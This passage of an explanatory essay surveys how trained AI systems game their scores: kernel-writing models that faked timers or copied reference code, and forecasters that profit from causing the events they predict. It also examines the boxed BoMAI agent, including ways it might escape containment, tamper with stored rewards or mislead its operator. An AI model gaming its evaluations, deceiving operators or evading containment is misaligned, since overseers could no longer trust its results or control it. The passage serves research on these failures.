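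Critics of this argument reject the premise that a trained system has reward as its goal. A forum essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the case for a family of methods called model-free policy gradients. In a simple version, a network with parameters θ produces an action a, receives a reward r, and training changes the parameters by

Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action and α is a small step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely, and a larger reward has a bigger effect. Nothing in this formula requires the network to represent r or to care about it. A robot rewarded for eating pizza might come to pursue pizza.

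The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward without meeting this definition. The argument doesn't cover planners that choose actions by predicting the reward each will bring, such as Ring and Orseau's.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers a system's goals directly from its reward function, but it is less reassuring about the system's behaviour. If the controller happened to cool its sensor during training, it would receive 9 points instead of 7, and training would make that action more likely whether or not the controller had any concept of a score. If it never tried the action, the extra points would have no effect. A system can therefore learn to tamper because training selects for actions that raise the recorded score, even if the system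 does not pursue the score itself.

### Programs that appear to run faster

Recent attempts to train AI systems to speed up code provide practical examples. The task is to write a *kernel*, a small program that performs an operation such as multiplying matrices on a graphics processor (GPU). The kernel must give the same output as a reference program in less time. As defined, the score depends only on whether the output is correct and how long the computation takes, but the recorded score also depends on a timer that runs on the same machine as the kernel.

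In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on this task with reinforcement learning. The reward was the reference program's measured running time divided by the new kernel's, so a kernel that took half as long scored 2. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 kernels the model produced (32.8%) exploited the timer by doing work that it didn't record. The apparent 18-fold overall speedup was entirely artificial.

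Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for all the work to finish. They also added a second model to inspect suspicious jumps in the score, a database of known exploits, and a limit on how much any very high score could influence training. The final system achieved an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times over the same 250 tasks. The average is higher because a few kernels became much faster, one by a factor of 120. The model had learned to write faster code, but the speedups were smaller than the faulty timer had recorded.

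The researchers also tried to reduce random errors. They ran each kernel many times over 30 minutes and repeated the measurement on another GPU if the speedup was above 3x. But if a kernel does work that the timer doesn't record, the same error can occur on every GPU. Thompson's proposal to test evolved circuits on several chips had the same weakness.

The model also found exploits that did not depend on the faulty timer setting. Some kernels shrank the problem they were supposed to solve. Others reused stored answers, which occasionally passed because the correctness check allowed small differences. Users of the published code found kernels that postponed the computation until after the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues observed that nobody can anticipate such exploits before training. This is a serious problem for a defence that relies on a list of known exploits.

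*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler cheating in early experiments with small models, which often copied the reference program instead of writing a new kernel. The paper suggests that when a model can't solve a task, cheating is likely to be the only way to earn a reward. The training method then magnifies the effect, because it takes 16 attempts at the same task, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation.

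Suppose 15 attempts fail and score zero, while one copies the reference program and passes. The copy gets a weight of about +3.9 in the next update, and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight of those 15 had passed honestly with the same score, the copy's weight would have been only about +0.9. Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model, which helped, but the new model still tended to rewrite the easy operations and leave the computationally heavy ones to the standard library. They stopped this by giving no reward to kernels that used the library's operations.

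In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) identified six types of exploit while training OpenAI's GPT-5 at the company Makora. All six faked the use of a new kernel. Some programs called the standard operation directly, or added a kernel that only copied the result or left it unchanged. Others ignored the new kernel's output, put the kernel in a branch that never ran, or defined it and never used it. Under the team's reward formula, a correct program that only matched the baseline's speed would have earned about 0.55 out of 1, while an honest attempt with a wrong output earned nothing.

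In these cases, the timer could be accurate even though the program broke the rule that it should contain a useful new kernel, so they are closer to the boat in the lagoon than to the cooled sensor. Some may not be cheating, since a model that defines a kernel and never calls it may have made a mistake. Tehrani and colleagues added a check that the program could reach its new kernel, and asked another copy of GPT-5 to look for subtler tricks.

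In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of exploits. They built a test of 235 kernel problems at the chipmaker Nvidia and ran teams of AI agents on it. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for exploiting the evaluation.

| Type of exploit | Submissions rejected | What happened to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Using less precise arithmetic than the task required | 259 | The code really ran faster, but it did an easier task |
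| Replacing the functions that report the time | 134 | The recorded time was false |
| Moving work where the timer did not record it | 100 | The recorded time left out part of the work |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | The timer measured a copy, not a computation |
| Other types | 29 | It varied |

The most common exploit did not alter the timer, so the total overstates how often agents tampered with the measurement. But 134 submissions, 3.3% of the agents' total, interfered with the program that measured their performance. This is very close to what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the reward function. The agents had a narrow task whose only stated objective was correct and fast code, and its designers understood the measuring program to be outside that task. So a closed score can reward interference outside the task in working systems as well as in thought experiments. The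 reported exploits all concerned the evaluation, and none involved taking resources from elsewhere or influencing people.

Lin and colleagues also used a defence that does not require a list of known exploits. For each problem, they calculated the minimum time the hardware would need to do the necessary arithmetic and move the data. They inspect any kernel that appears to run faster than this limit. The check can still miss exploits that produce smaller apparent speedups, and it can sometimes flag a legitimate shortcut, because the calculation considers the size of the data but not its values. They also have people review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because new exploits still appear.

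### Selection by the score or pursuit of it

Selection is enough to explain the copied programs in Baronio and colleagues' experiments. A model that sometimes copies its reference, perhaps because it can't do anything better, will copy more often if only the copies earn rewards. GPT-5's unused and meaningless kernels could have become more common in the same way, although GPT-5 was also capable enough to understand what the checks tested for.

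CUDA-L1 is harder to interpret because the model could see scores. Li and colleagues used each score to update the model, but also put earlier kernels and their scores into its instructions and asked it to analyse why some did better. This makes the policy-gradient argument that a network need not represent its reward less reassuring. The model could have noticed that kernels with a certain trick scored well and deliberately reused it, or it could have imitated successful examples without understanding that the timer was wrong. The share of kernels that exploited the timer is consistent with both explanations.

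The Nvidia agents provide better evidence of pursuit. In the procedure Lin and colleagues describe, the agents submitted kernels, received measurements and passed valid solutions to the next group, with no retraining between rounds. Selection within the experiment could still spread a successful trick, but some agent first had to write code that replaced a timing function. That code does nothing to speed up the computation, so it is hard to explain unless the agent was responding to the measurement in some way. But the agent might have learned the habit in earlier training, or interpreted its instructions as a request for a good measurement.

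A direct test would offer an agent two kernels, one that runs faster without improving the recorded time and one that improves only the recorded time, and explain the difference. A reward optimizer, as the forum essay defines it, would reliably submit the second. The researchers would also have to vary the instructions, because an agent told to get the best recorded time could submit the second kernel out of obedience.

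## Forecasts that change the events they are scored on

A forecaster is about the simplest narrow system whose score depends on the outside world, because it only produces one number and receives one score. Suppose a program forecasts the probability of a bank run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them. Its objective is world-directed, because the score depends on what depositors do. But whether the program can gain by influencing depositors depends on how its designers score it.

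If the designers train the program to forecast bank runs using a fixed set of past cases, its forecasts cannot affect the outcomes. A bank in the dataset either failed in 1931 or did not, whatever the program outputs, so there is no incentive to influence the run. If a newspaper publishes the forecast and the designers score it on what happens next, the forecast can change what depositors do, and so affect both the run and the score.

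King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that makes itself true. Machine-learning researchers use the broader term *performative* for any prediction that affects what it predicts, following *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that AI forecasts will influence society more as they approach the accuracy of the best human forecasters, and calls for research on self-fulfilling forecasts.

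### A program that gains by causing a bank run

Under the logarithmic score, a program that forecasts a run with probability p receives ln p if the run happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The score is *strictly proper*, which means that if the forecast cannot affect the event, only the true probability gives the highest expected score.

Now suppose that any forecast above 0.5 frightens depositors and raises the probability of a run to 0.95, while any lower forecast leaves it at 0.10. Both 0.95 and 0.10 are then honest forecasts, because each is correct once the newspaper has published it. Their expected scores are:

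0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ −0.20

0.10 × ln 0.10 + 0.90 × ln 0.90 ≈ −0.33

A program that maximises its expected score will publish 0.95 and cause the run, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict and the score doesn't include harm to depositors. If a low forecast left only a 2% chance of a run, forecasting 0.02 would score about −0.10, and the same program would publish that instead and keep the bank open.

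Myopia does not help, because the forecast influences depositors before it is scored, and the forecaster already gives no weight to anything after that one score. The designers could score the forecast before depositors reacted, but then they would have no outcome to score it against.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is often inaccurate

In this example the program at least forecasts honestly, because small changes in its forecast do not affect depositors. When a forecast's effect is gradual, a program can usually score better by misreporting. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) write f(p) for the probability of the event after a forecast of p. A forecast is honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning that f(p) = p. They prove that under broad conditions on f, including smoothness, the best-scoring forecast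 is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

In a simple formula from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the true probability is a weighted average of the forecast and what the probability would have been without one. With equal weights and an original probability of 0.40, a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.20 + p/2. The only honest forecast is 0.40, which has an expected logarithmic score of −0.67. But a forecast of 0.18 lowers the true probability to 0.29 and raises the expected score to −0.64. Near the honest forecast, a small misreport reduces accuracy very little, while the gain from making the event more predictable is proportional to the size of the misreport.

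Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, using a score based on squared errors. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. All the simulated cases responded linearly to forecasts, so this average indicates how large the errors can be but not how large they are in practice.

For events with two outcomes, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event can choose a score that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they want. But the stakes then become extremely uneven. A human forecaster might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes were high. And if several honest forecasts exist,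 the score still favours either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can guarantee the same accuracy for events with three or more outcomes.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Since a change of score doesn't solve the problem in general, designers can instead change when they give one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

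1. The oracle gives its answer before anyone can see it.
2. A random device decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. This is called an erasure.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the event and scores the answer against it.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.10 when nobody publishes a forecast. After an erasure, the expected score is −0.33 for an answer of 0.10 and −2.70 for an answer of 0.95. If erasures happen one time in a hundred, the expected rewards are −0.0033 and −0.027. The oracle therefore does best by answering 0.10, and frightening depositors would not increase its reward.

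In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw an ordinary question-answering system as a diagram with arrows from the answer to the state of the world, and from both of these to the reward. When the random device lets people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the arrows into the reward disappear. When it keeps the answer hidden, the arrow from the answer to the world disappears. The system is therefore never rewarded for influencing the world through its answer.

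The main drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecasts were erased unread, each company earned a fixed amount. If they were published, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of its forecast, so a company that would have earned 10 earned 13 after a published forecast of 10. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. The network also learned only when its forecasts were erased, so designers have to give up some answers to train the system.

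In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that someone who asks a question and reads the answer is never in the world the answer describes. This is a serious problem for an investor choosing between the 26 companies. It matters much less for a warning, because people want to prevent what would happen if they did nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of future risks, which ought to become false because people act on them. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so designers don't have to hide any real answers. The system then needs a good model of what happens when nobody reads its answers.

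The design can fail if the oracle can influence the random device. Logarithmic scores are negative and an unscored answer earns zero, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures. The design can also fail if the answer can tamper with the automated scorer, which receives the answer even when it is hidden from people. A third failure can occur if operators ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they read the second answer, that forecast can influence the outcome used to score the first oracle.

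### Restricting the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. The restriction is meant to stop the oracle from persuading somebody to release it, which would be hard to do in one word.

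This removes elaborate manipulation but not self-fulfilling forecasts. If the only permitted answers about the bank are 0.95 and 0.10, the program still scores best by causing the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this and recommend questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. Identifying such questions requires some knowledge of how people will react.

A short list also limits how much information the oracle can give, and splitting a question between oracles can undo the protection. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which take ten bits to distinguish. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, but their halves could also combine into a dangerous message. To avoid this, the operators must check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, which is possible only if half an answer can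 be checked by itself.

### Asking what would follow from each response

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each way that people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. A wave of infections occurs unless officials impose social distancing, which they do whenever a forecast puts the chance of a wave above 50%. No single forecast can be correct. But a forecast of a wave without distancing and no wave with it is correct whatever the officials decide. This works because the forecast affects infections only through that decision, and each part of the forecast takes the decision as given.

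The program can still influence the decision. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats a numerical example from earlier work that also fits a troubled bank. Suppose the bank has a 50% chance of survival if a regulator lends it money and a 25% chance otherwise. Honest forecasts lead the regulator to lend, and the program's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the program instead forecasts only a 20% chance with a loan, the regulator doesn't lend, so that false forecast is never tested. The program is then scored only on its other forecast, the correct 25%, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

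Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores can't prevent this in general. One remedy is to reward the program according to how well the decision turns out, but the regulator has to state exactly how good each outcome is. Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the advantage of predictable events. The loss in an expected logarithmic score comes partly from the event's unpredictability and partly from the forecast's inaccuracy. The two honest forecasts of a bank run have expected scores of −0.20 and −0.33, and all of that loss comes from unpredictability. If the designers could score inaccuracy alone, both forecasts would score zero and the program would gain nothing by causing the run.

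Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate inaccuracy alone for some other common scores. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each possible response to the same forecast, but a bank faces a particular crisis only once. Designers would have to pool outcomes from similar banks and hope the banks were similar enough. The method also gives the two honest forecasts the same expected score, so something else has to determine which one the program publishes.

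Hudson's solution is to have two programs compete. Each program's score is its own logarithmic score minus the other's, and for each option the regulator believes whichever forecast is more favourable. Suppose one program falsely says that a loan would give the bank a 20% chance of survival, while the other truthfully says 50%. The regulator lends, and their expected logarithmic scores are −0.916 and −0.693. After subtraction, the dishonest program scores −0.22 and the honest one 0.22. If both give the same false forecast, each scores zero, and either could score higher by telling the truth. Steering the regulator towards a more predictable option no longer raises a program's score, because it makes the event equally easy for both programs to predict.

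The proof assumes that both programs know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained some programs in a way that accounted for their influence on the decision. Without competition, they became more accurate about the chosen action, but their overall accuracy fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. The method can still fail if the options are too broad. For example, if "lend" covers loans of many sizes, a forecast could influence the size of the loan.

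### When several honest answers exist

Both 0.95 and 0.10 could be honest forecasts for the bank, so a guarantee of honesty wouldn't determine which one to publish. Heitzig regards this choice as the real danger, rather than the influence of forecasts in general, because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. A capable system could choose among honest answers to bring about outcomes it favoured.

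Heitzig's remedy is to publish a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. If readers act on any part of the set, the resulting probability must also be in the set, and every probability in the set must be one that could result this way. In one example, investors read a forecast of a startup's chance of success. That chance would be 0.4 without a forecast, but forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. The smallest set that satisfies the rule covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40, so it omits 0.8 and 0.9. A more even-handed version includes every self-confirming value and runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

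This removes the system's choice, but the designers still have to choose between the two versions. The even-handed one is so wide that the founder would learn very little from it. In Heitzig's example, publishing it gives the startup about a 41% chance, close to the chance it would have had anyway.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead have a separate program choose between self-confirming forecasts. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its designers never select a version of it because of what its published forecasts caused. It estimates what would happen after each possible forecast. The program then applies written criteria that people can inspect, such as a preference for less predicted harm. In the bank example, the program could publish 0.10. This openly uses the forecast to influence depositors, but the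 designers can see and change the criteria behind the choice.

### Searching for influence or settling into it

A forecast can also become self-confirming without any program searching for that result. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a company that would earn 10 without a forecast earns 7 plus 60% of any published forecast. Suppose the designers abandon erasures and repeatedly retrain the network on published forecasts and the resulting profits. A forecast of 10 produces a profit of 13, so the next forecast is 13. The next two profits are 14.8 and 15.9, and later ones gradually approach 17.5, where the forecast and the profit agree. The network only fits the latest data at each step, but the company ends up earning 75% more than it would have without forecasts.

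Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish this process from maximising the score over all possible forecasts. In their bank-run example, the honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the first forecast is 0.50, the probability of a run is 0.476. Retraining on enough similar cases makes 0.476 the next forecast, and later forecasts keep falling towards 0.1. If the first forecast is 0.70, later forecasts rise to 0.9 instead. The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected logarithmic score, so the program's starting point, rather than a better score, explains which one it reaches.

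To tell the two processes apart, researchers could start several copies of a program from different forecasts in a simulated world where one self-confirming forecast scores better than the others. Copies that only settle through retraining would end up with different forecasts, while copies that search effectively for ways to influence events would tend to reach the best-scoring one. The distinction matters less to the depositors, who can suffer a run either way, than to the program's designers. A program that only settles does not resist attempts to change its forecast, and designers could lead it to a better result by starting it from a different one.

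Retraining doesn't always settle. If the companies' profits rose by 120% of the forecast instead of 60%, forecasts would go from 10 to 19 to 29.8 and continue to grow. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty on large forecasts can stop this. Suppose profits rise by β times the forecast, and the model is trained to minimize its squared error plus δ times the square of the forecast. Retraining then converges if β is between zero and 1 + δ, but the penalty makes the forecasts less accurate. With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, the forecast settles at 8.75 while the company earns 17.5. In more general settings, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues) proves that finding even an approximately stable model becomes intractable once the forecast's influence on outcomes is slightly too strong for simple retraining to work.

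Training methods that ignore a forecast's influence may also fail to stop a capable program from using that influence. The forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that such a program may still optimise outcomes to find a self-confirming answer. Hudson describes other routes to the same behaviour. A program might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, or learn from historical data and then apply what it learned when it has information that its forecasts can influence the world. Competition between companies could also favour forecasters whose influence makes them look accurate, even if no training step rewards influence directly.

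Bengio and colleagues reply that training on a fixed dataset gives no signal to guide a program towards influential answers, so a dangerous program would have to arise by accident. They prove that this is improbable if dangerous programs are rare to begin with and training does not happen to favour them. Their argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. But the forecast of 0.95 that causes a bank run is a single answer with no error, so preventing that run depends on the separate program that chooses what to publish.

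## Sealing an episode off from the outside world

A forecasting program that maximises one score can still gain by causing a bank run, because depositors react to its forecast before the score arrives. If nothing outside could react until the score was final, causing a run would not improve its score. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) used this principle to design an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). They proved that, under certain assumptions, it eventually has no reason to influence anything outside its room.

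BoMAI is general rather than narrow, since in theory it could learn any task that a person can judge. Its reward is whatever that person decides to give, so its objective also depends on the real world. If the design works, even a very capable agent with a real-world objective can have no incentive to interfere with most of the world.

### The room and the agent

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer completes the episode by giving every remaining step a reward of 0 and an empty reply, and then the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode, and a time limit stops any episode from lasting forever. The operator is there to judge answers, not to guard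 the machine, so a program can replace the operator if it can score the task.

The agent learns *world-models*, programs that predict the replies and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. At the start of each episode, it picks the model that is most probable given everything it has observed, then plans the actions with the highest expected total reward for that episode. It gives no weight to rewards in later episodes.

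In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Michael Cohen explains in the discussion under his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) that an agent exploring by itself would eventually try killing everyone to check whether that yielded more reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.

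### Why outside influence earns nothing

The argument for safety has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. Those actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards.
4. So affecting the outside world in any particular way does not help to raise those rewards.

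In a causal diagram, paths lead from BoMAI's actions, through the operator who walks out of the door, to the outside world and then to the rewards of later episodes. But no path leads through the outside world to a reward in the same episode, and only rewards in the same episode count as utility.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.8 per step, for a total of 8. BoMAI could also persuade the operator to leave after three steps and set up something that guarantees the full reward of 10 in every later episode. An agent that added up rewards over 100 episodes would get 2.4 + 99 × 10 = 992.4 from this plan and 800 from honest work, so it would choose the plan. BoMAI counts only the current episode's reward, so it compares 2.4 with 8 and keeps working.

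But if the operator stays for all ten steps and carries out the plan afterwards, the episode earns 8 either way. BoMAI breaks such ties arbitrarily, so, like the program with only 40 conjectures to settle, it has no reason to leave the outside world alone.

The rule about the door also gives BoMAI an incentive to keep the operator in the room. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai imagines an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if they do, BoMAI would say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the remaining steps would earn no reward. Dai later suggested that the operator give a single reward for the whole episode, so that BoMAI would gain nothing from a longer stay, and Cohen accepted this change.

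### Rewards "set in silicon"

BoMAI learns its world-model from experience, and the four-step argument describes its behaviour only if outside influence is also useless according to that model. Cohen and colleagues raise the main difficulty themselves. Somebody could still change the episode's rewards after the door opens, because they are "set in silicon" rather than stone, stored in the computer's memory.

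One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number in the computer's memory, including any later changes. If nobody has ever altered the memory, these two numbers have always been the same. But the models predict different rewards for a plan in which the operator, tricked by BoMAI, leaves and then starts a process that changes all ten stored rewards to 1. This plan earns 8 under the typed-reward model, the same as honest work, but 10 under the stored-reward model, so BoMAI would choose it if it used that model.

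More experience of normal operation doesn't settle which model is right. By Bayes' rule,

P(stored | data) / P(typed | data) = [P(stored) / P(typed)] × [P(data | stored) / P(data | typed)].

Both models predict the same data as long as nobody tampers, so the last factor is always 1. If the stored-reward model starts out slightly more probable, it will still be slightly more probable after a million episodes without tampering. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, so even a slight advantage determines which model it uses.

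The designers' diagram could therefore be correct while the agent acts on a different one. This problem differs from that of channels the designers fail to notice, such as the radio signals in Layzell's laboratory. Better knowledge of the room would not solve it, because the mistake is in what the agent has learned. Cohen and Hutter's later paper with Michael Osborne, about agents that have to learn what their reward means, depends on the same ambiguity.

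### A prior that favours a frozen world

The data can't separate the two models, so the agent has to rely on its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to models before it has observed anything. Cohen and colleagues chose a prior that assigns lower probability to models that use more memory during an episode.

Each world-model is a simple computer (a Turing machine) with two stores of working memory. During an episode, the model can use only a store of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use an unlimited store but can't output rewards. The model's prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor that depends on the program. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also count the machine's internal states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding one cell.

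The typed-reward model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and track only the room. It can compute outside events after the episode, when memory is unconstrained. The stored-reward model has to compute what will happen outside before it can output the episode's rewards. It must fit that computation into the limited store, which should make ℓ larger.

Suppose the typed-reward model needs 1,000 cells and the stored-reward model needs 1,050. (These numbers are invented, and real ones would be far larger.) With β = 0.9, the 50 extra cells reduce the stored-reward model's prior probability by a factor of about 194. If a simpler program made that model a thousand times more probable, it would still have the higher prior. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 10¹⁵, so the typed-reward model would have the higher prior even then.

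A smaller β also makes the agent slower to learn. At β = 0.5, every extra cell halves a model's prior probability, so a detailed model that needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one has to fit the data 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times better before it becomes the more probable of the two.

### The theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards match a feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. The number the operator types is such a feature, but the number in memory a year later is not, because the operator could change it after leaving. The match has to hold for every possible sequence of actions, not just the ones the agent has tried.

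The *Space Requirements Assumption* is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. "Accurate" here refers only to predictions about the actions the agent actually takes. The intuition is that modelling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

Given this assumption, the *Eventual Benignity theorem* concerns the probability that, from some episode onwards, the agent's most probable model is always benign. As β approaches zero, this probability approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

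- With probability 1, the most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires.
- As β approaches zero, so does the chance that models using more memory than the true one keep returning to the top.
- By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would have to use more memory than the true one.

So once the most probable model is accurate and uses no more memory than the true one, it must be benign.

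The proof also gives some idea of the remaining risk. If the true model's prior probability is more than 1,000 times the combined prior probability of all the models that use more memory, the chance that those models keep returning is less than 1 in 1,000. But designers can't calculate this ratio, because they don't know which model is true. They also can't use the theorem to work out which β to choose or how many episodes to wait.

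### Evidence from ten control tasks

To look for evidence about the assumption, Cohen and colleagues used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They measured a task's size by the number of variables in its state. From the public leaderboard, they took the agents that used neural networks and scored above the median, and for each task they recorded the narrowest network, counting a network's width as that of its widest hidden layer.

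| Variables in the task's state | Width of the narrowest successful network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 (two tasks) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 (two tasks) |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 (two tasks) |

Larger tasks tended to have wider networks, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence and present it mainly to show that researchers could test the assumption. The two tasks with 24 variables are an easy and a hard version of the same walking exercise, yet their networks differ in width by a factor of four, so width must reflect more than the size of the state. Programmers also often choose widths out of habit, and a narrower network might have worked just as well. Cohen and colleagues suggest a better test, comparing one environment with another that contains everything in the first and more, but they found no data of that kind.

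Even a clear result from such a test wouldn't settle whether the assumption holds, because it covers *every* accurate model that isn't benign. One unusually compact exception could make it false, however strong the average tendency. Commenters on an early draft, which relied on a different assumption, described how a model might represent outside events with little extra memory. An operator thinks about the future while deciding what to type, so a model that predicts the operator may already have to represent some of what will happen outside. Cohen replied that an operator imagines only a fraction of the relevant events. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much memory the rest would take.

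### How good the seal has to be

Step 2 of the argument depends on the room being sealed. Cohen and colleagues propose that the operator sit in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

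They assume that information can travel only by light, gravitational waves, vibrations in matter or moving pieces of matter. Vibrations are the hardest to block, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. They suggest cancelling most of the vibration in the support and masking the rest with random noise. They also consider neutrinos, which an operator could in principle block to send signals, but a human body stops only one every few years.

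*How BoMAI Might fail*, a later forum post, suggests that the computer might defeat the design by running its cooling fans so that their vibrations meet at the joint connecting a pressure sensor and slowly work it loose. The post also suggests that the operator could claw through the concrete to the computer because no vacuum separates them, but this overlooks the vacuum around the glass box. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objects more generally that nobody can prove that an escape is physically impossible, only that it is impossible under present physics, and a superintelligent machine might understand physics better than its builders.

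Cohen argues that BoMAI has no reason to get out of its box only if the box is secure. If a signal could leave the room and affect the operator's typing or the computer's memory before the episode ended, BoMAI could influence its current rewards through the outside world. It would then have an incentive to do so, which is why its indifference can't make up for a poor seal.

In a reply to *How BoMAI Might fail*, one reader doubts that a trained agent would look for such a leak, since training need not make reward the agent's goal. The post's author answers that training would have rewarded an agent that tried to maximise the current in one wire of its reward circuit. These points matter for any trained system that approximates BoMAI, but they don't change the analysis of BoMAI itself, which explicitly searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

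### Persuading the operator

The theorem doesn't protect the operator, because BoMAI's text can influence the operator's mind, and through it the reward, entirely inside the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. Dai thinks it more than 90% likely that, if episodes and messages are long enough, the best strategy is something like hypnosis or winning the operator over to a worldview that favours generous rewards. Another commenter concludes that the system would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator.

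Cohen and colleagues think people can fix bad answers by trial and error. If a proposal fails, a better-informed team can go in, hear a new proposal, and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. Dai objects that the counterargument is also selected to sound good, so the team would need a reply to it, then a reply to that reply, and so on through an exponentially growing tree. Cohen concedes that the tree is exponential but expects operators to get better at recognising bad reasoning.

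The 2021 paper describes two variants that might produce more accurate answers. In one, two agents argue opposite sides of a question in the same sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, BoMAI receives no reward. It chooses what to tell the operator by maximising the expected logarithmic score of the forecast the operator then makes. BoMAI predicts how the events will turn out without treating them as consequences of its own actions, so it has no incentive to rig them. This addresses the problem of the program that causes a bank run, although people would still have to be sure that BoMAI's learned model ignores its influence on those events.

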